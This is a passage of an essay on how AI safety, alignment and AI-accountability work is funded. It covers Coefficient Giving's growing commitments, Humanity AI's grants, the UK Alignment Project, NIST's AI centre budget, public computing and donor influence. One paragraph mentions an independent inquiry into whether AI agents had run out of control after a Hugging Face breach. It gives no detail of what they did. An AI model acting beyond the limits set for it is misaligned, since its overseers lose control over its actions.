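The $336 million figure comes from a 2023 overview on the internet forum LessWrong. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) quotes the sentence it is based on: the grantmaker had given away about $2.8 billion since 2017 and spent about 12% of that on AI safety. Loi and colleagues say the money was for safety research "focused on alignment", but the overview's category is AI safety as a whole, so the figure may be too high for alignment alone. It is also much too low as a guide to present spending.

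They also object to donors paying for staff in government. For European readers, they compare the fellow in Senator Heinrich's office to an adviser whom a foundation places with a member of the European Parliament who then becomes chair of the committee writing the EU's AI law. They think the American arrangement is less transparent than EU lobbying rules usually allow.

Their last complaint is that the research leaves the companies' business models alone. In job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in late August 2025, they found what they considered substantial hiring for work on speculative scenarios and fewer research openings on AI's effects on society. They accepted the companies' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as justified, so the complaint does not cover all safety spending. Job advertisements are weak evidence because they show which posts were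 vacant that week, not how much a company spends.

The Alignment Project's backers are better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among them. These companies can obviously use the project's results, since a model that ignores instructions is a poor product. They have much less reason to pay for research into whether governments should buy their models at all.

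The complaint doesn't fit some independent donors well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for a fund called SFF. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. A veto committee would threaten a developer's profits more than most bias audits do. But Tallinn can get one only by influencing the law, which AlgorithmWatch also dislikes. Funding only technical work leaves business models alone, so a donor who wants to change them has to enter politics.

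Some donors also have financial ties to the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested in that round. Such ties give a grantee who wants to criticise Anthropic reason to wonder how the funder will react, although an investor who wants a committee that could veto the company's products is hardly acting out of simple self-interest.

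### The sums in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the six-year total that AlgorithmWatch cites. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

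The table in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds up to roughly $550 million from all listed funders in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The table lists Coefficient Giving's 2025 total as $400 million, about $50 million more than the organisation's own figure for a narrower set of programmes.

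Public funding for alignment research is on a different scale. The British government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced £27 million for 60 alignment projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The government promised a second round for the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

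Rights-oriented funders have their own coalition, Humanity AI. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, promised it $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Its first pooled grants, in May 2026, included $500,000 each for CDT, the AI Now Institute, TechEquity and the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded (Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026)).

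In September, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invited applications for another $10 million, limited to education, work and culture. That leaves out democracy and security, the two priorities closest to civil-liberties groups' work. A union could apply for money to challenge software that ranks its members, but a group wanting to audit a police system would probably have to find funding elsewhere.

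Company-linked giving is harder to classify. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, offers $50 million to American non-profits through its People-First AI Fund. According to fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (2026), the money is for organisations that use AI to improve community services, culture and public-interest media. Such grants may do a lot of good, but they pay charities to adopt AI, and auditing AI requires separate funding.

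| Programme | Amount | Roughly per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $1 billion | The same |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | One round so far | Alignment |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | $100 million | Democracy, education, culture, work and security |
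| People-First AI Fund | $50 million | $50 million in 2026 | Non-profits that use AI |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving alone will commit about ten times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI does in an average year. The true gap could be smaller, because Coefficient's commitments cover several years of work and the ten foundations also make digital rights grants outside the coalition. It could also be larger, because much of Humanity AI's money will go to schools, artists and journalists rather than accountability research. AlgorithmWatch is right that the imbalance is large, and it has grown since the group published its paper.

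### The case that alignment is underfunded

People who fear a catastrophe instead compare alignment funding with spending on AI development. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year, about 145 times the $550 million that all the funders in the bulletin gave to AI safety in 2025. Training one model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $144 million at the rental price assumed earlier, four times the total funding in the Alignment Project's first round.

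The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because data centres also run existing models for customers and the $550 million excludes developers' internal spending on safety. But even if that internal spending were ten times as large as the donations, the total would be only about 8% of Microsoft's budget for one year.

A ratio cannot show how much alignment research is worth funding. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff's time is the main limit on its giving. It encourages grantees to pay higher salaries to attract talent. If skilled people are scarcer than money, another billion dollars would at first increase salaries more than the amount of research.

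The same argument implies that rights-oriented work is even shorter of money than alignment, though the argument's supporters may not intend this. The $80 billion is 800 times Humanity AI's $100 million a year, compared with 145 times the funding for alignment. So the argument answers AlgorithmWatch's claim that alignment gets too much money, but not its claim that accountability gets too little.

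A more useful test is whether anyone would fund the work without donations or taxes. Developers profit from models that follow instructions, so they will fund some alignment research themselves. They have weaker reasons to fund work that becomes useful only with much more capable systems, or to publish results that would help a rival. Nobody profits from discovering that a welfare office has wronged its claimants. There is therefore a good case for using donations and taxes in both fields, though it is weakest for short-term alignment work that makes a product easier to sell.

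Safety advocates also criticise a donor's priorities. In *AI #161 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year, mostly on health, jobs and community programmes, when its stake in OpenAI is worth more than $100 billion. He thinks the foundation exists to ensure that humanity survives and benefits from AGI, and that curing Alzheimer's disease would not achieve this. He says foundations normally spend 5% of their assets each year, which would be at least $5 billion in this case. Mowshowitz wants the money spent on safety, while AlgorithmWatch might want it spent on accountability, but both have reason to worry about a funder whose wealth depends on the value of one AI company.

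### Government laboratories

A government laboratory could reduce this dependence on donors. Britain gave its AI Security Institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. The annual budget is about $88 million at the exchange rate implied by Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

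The American equivalent, a unit of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has about $10 million a year. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For the 2026 budget year, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge to promote the use of AI in science that is worth 500 times the centre's annual budget.

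On 21 April ARI (2026) and 25 other signatories asked the House Appropriations Committee to maintain and increase funding for NIST and its AI centre. The signatories included New America's Open Technology Institute, Public Knowledge and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, along with the software company Workday, a trade association, and safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They argued that NIST can develop the tests and standards that any federal AI law would depend on, and that American competitiveness requires it. EFF, the ACLU, EPIC and CDT did not sign, but that is not evidence that they oppose the request.

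The administration has since asked for more money for the centre and less for the agency around it. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give these figures:

| | 2026 budget | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI centre | $11.0 million | $28.0 million |
| NIST's laboratory programmes | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |
| NIST in total, without projects earmarked by Congress | $1,183.9 million | $854.0 million |

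A civil-liberties group has reason to look at both parts of the request. The larger centre would test commercial systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, study Chinese models and promote the adoption of American AI. Gates and Szakal do not list discrimination or other rights issues among its tasks. NIST's laboratories have done such work, reporting in 2019 that many face-recognition programs produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. The request would protect AI research in general from the cuts but does not single out tests of this kind.

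In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

A bigger budget would not make the centre independent. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing research, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a repost of a news report. If that account is right, taxpayers are paying for tests whose results they cannot see. Congress could make part of the budget depend on publication, with an exception for details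 that would help an attacker, and give the director a fixed term.

### Paying the investigators

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that when no public body pays, private donors may support the investigators. Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped carry out an independent inquiry. Coefficient Giving mentions his work in explaining its grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years. A donor who worries about AI takeover therefore supports one of the organisations the public relied on to find out whether AI agents had run out of control, though this does not make the inquiry's findings wrong.

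Funding from OpenAI would have created a more obvious conflict of interest. In their July letter, Public Citizen and its allies asked Congress to investigate, which would put the cost on taxpayers, but none of their three requests concerned a budget.

Congress could instead charge developers a fee set by law and give the money to an independent board. If the fee were 0.1% of revenue, a company with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000 a year, and one with $30 billion would pay $30 million, slightly more than the administration wants for the whole AI centre. A developer could not choose its investigator or stop paying after a critical report. The board would still need protection from officials, and it might become reluctant to recommend anything that would shrink the industry funding it. A fixed minimum of funding from general taxation would reduce that risk.

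### Public computing

EFF was most specific about computing power. In its March 2024 letter on SB 1047, it backed CalCompute, the proposed public cluster, as a way to counter the threat of an AI market that only large companies can afford to enter. Its support required that California be "willing to fund this project fully" and that the cluster not depend, "through contracts or other secretive agreements", on the companies it was meant to compete with.

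The second condition would be hard to meet. A state can rent capacity from a large cloud company, which is quick but leaves the company in control of the price and the machines. If the state buys its own chips, it still needs a supplier, though a supplier can't cut off access as easily as a cloud company can. Britain's Alignment Project has taken the opposite course by accepting support from two of the world's largest cloud companies. EFF was writing about a cluster, not research grants, but its reasoning raises the same concern about grants.

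Rough arithmetic shows what "fully" might mean. At $2 per chip-hour, $36 million would keep about 2,000 chips running for a year. That cluster would need four years to complete the training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier, which takes 72 million chip-hours. A public cluster of this size could not compete with a frontier developer, but it could help university researchers a great deal. An auditor testing an open-weight model on eight chips for a month would use about $11,500 worth of computing.

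A cluster too small for frontier training would also do little to speed up the race, a possible worry about public money among people who fear a catastrophe. The researchers who use it may find dangers that developers missed. But if they used a state cluster to audit the state's police, the government would know who they were and what they were running. The warrant rules and deletion dates that privacy groups want for commercial clouds should apply to the state's records too.

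Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 ended that version of CalCompute along with the safety rules. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a statement from one of the bill's sponsors, lamented the loss of both and blamed the technology industry's money and influence. SB 53 later revived the plan in a weaker form. It provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it, so EFF's first condition is still the decisive one.

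### Whether money moves between causes

AlgorithmWatch's complaint matters most if the same money could have gone to accountability research. A single donor can move money between causes. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) initially suggested that AI and similar priorities were reducing grants for global health, but data added later changed some of its conclusions.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before. As a rough check, taking those figures as exactly $1 billion and 50% puts the 2024 total at about $667 million.

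| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million |
| Everything else | $499 million | $649 million |
| AI share of the total | 25% | 35% |

AI took a larger share of Coefficient Giving's funding, but funding for its other causes also grew by about 30%. The organisation expects its giving to global health and farm animal welfare to grow in 2026 as well. These figures do not support the idea that AI safety has taken money from the organisation's other causes, though funding for those causes might have grown even faster without it.

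They reveal less about accountability research. Donors who support alignment because they fear extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, or kept the money. Most of them probably would not have paid for audits of welfare systems. Government budgets are different because a committee divides a limited total between NIST's laboratories and its AI centre in the same bill. Rights groups therefore stand to gain more from arguing over that division than from persuading Moskovitz.

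Accountability research could also lose staff to alignment research, even if its own funding didn't fall. A good auditor of machine-learning systems could do useful work in either field, and a safety organisation with $35 million a year can offer her more than a privacy group that has just won a $500,000 grant.

### Whether money buys opinions

A donor can gain influence by changing a group's position or by funding a group that already agrees with the donor. Funding a group that already agrees is far more common in ordinary philanthropy, and it still affects policy because the group can hire more people and answer more consultations. Possible signs that a donor has changed a group's position are a shift soon after a grant or silence about the donor's own conduct.

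CDT told California in April 2025 that frontier model developers should disclose their safeguards, 13 months before its grant from Humanity AI, so the timing does not suggest that the grant bought its position. Gebru called talk of extinction a diversion in 2023, long before her institute received its grant. Some of the foundations may have supported these organisations earlier, so the dates are reassuring but not conclusive. The same reasoning should also apply to safety researchers who held their views before they had rich donors.

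Both camps openly pay to influence policy. The Mellon Foundation describes CDT's grant as money for "advocacy and regulatory engagement". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* states the coalition's political purpose in its headline. On the safety side, Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. AlgorithmWatch could still object that a senator's adviser paid for by a funder appears to work only for the senator, whereas everyone knows that a paid advocate is an advocate. That is the better version of its objection, and it would apply equally to a privacy foundation that paid for a senator's adviser.

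Companies also spend money on politics. Zvi Mowshowitz describes how a political committee associated with OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen ran advertisements against Alex Bores, one of the state legislators behind New York's RAISE Act. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, publicly called the campaign an own goal. People paid by a company do not always agree with it, and the same may be true of grant recipients, though a small charity has less freedom to disagree than an employee with a public following.

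Safety advocates are also suspicious of the OpenAI Foundation's gifts. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks paying for good causes is partly a way to win immunity from critics. The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that curing diseases is good whatever its effect on critics. Both can be right. A charity that accepts the money could protect itself by publishing the grant's terms.

The Alignment Project offers a partial safeguard. Particle.news reports that OpenAI promised its contribution would not affect which projects are chosen, and the AI Security Institute oversees the selection. But Zico Kolter, one of the project's advisers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The institute could strengthen confidence in the selection by publishing how advisers with such ties withdraw from decisions.

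The donors of civil-liberties groups deserve the same scrutiny. In 2024 EFF counted more than 30,000 active donors and members. If they all gave the same amount, each would provide about 0.003% of the total, so no single member could dictate a position. Real donations are uneven, and a group with many small donors may still avoid a stance that would anger thousands of them at once. Mozilla's case is more delicate because its foundation belongs to Humanity AI, which gives priority to projects that use open models, and Mozilla has an interest in those models. A grantee that came to think open weights were dangerous would be in an awkward position, as would a Coefficient grantee that decided extinction risk was a distraction.

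An annual report is most useful when it shows what share of the budget the largest donor provides, whether that donor restricted the money to one subject, and when the grant began. Many reports only list donors' names in broad bands by gift size. Complete donor lists would conflict with the donor privacy these groups defend. In 2021 the ACLU supported charities that did not want to give California the names of their major donors, and the Supreme Court ruled for the charities. Naming foundations and companies but not individual members would largely address concerns about both transparency and privacy.

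### Alignment tools and wronged claimants

Supporters of alignment research sometimes argue that it will also help accountability, since nobody can hold a system to account without understanding it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test of that claim. From 2016 the government used automated calculations to tell hundreds of thousands of people that they had been overpaid benefits and owed money. The calculations often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second. Her income averages $500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would wrongly record $500 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits.

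A pocket calculator is enough to find the error. The victims lacked an official who would listen and a lawyer who could make the government defend its calculation in court. In 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid that one such debt was unlawful. More alignment research would not have helped, because the software did what the department wanted.

Alignment could even make such a scheme worse, because a system that reliably carries out an unlawful policy will harm more people than one that makes obvious mistakes, unless its designers have built it to refuse. Foundation spending on useful AI raises the same difficulty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders will spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. A tool that finds evidence for a public defender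 could protect someone's rights, but EFF would want to know whether the social workers' tool plays any part in deciding to remove a child from a home.

Interpretability tools become more relevant when an agency replaces a formula with a large language model, because a lawyer can no longer check the arithmetic. An auditor can still learn a lot without them by submitting 1,000 case files twice, changing only the claimants' names. If the model recommends refusing 120 of the first set and 150 of the second, the names probably affect the outcome. Interpretability tools could then help find the cause and show whether a repair removed it or only hid it. But the auditor would need access to the model, which the agency or its supplier might refuse. A funder that wants its alignment grants to help claimants could require grantees to publish their tools and, with an agency's permission, try them on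 a system that already decides real cases.
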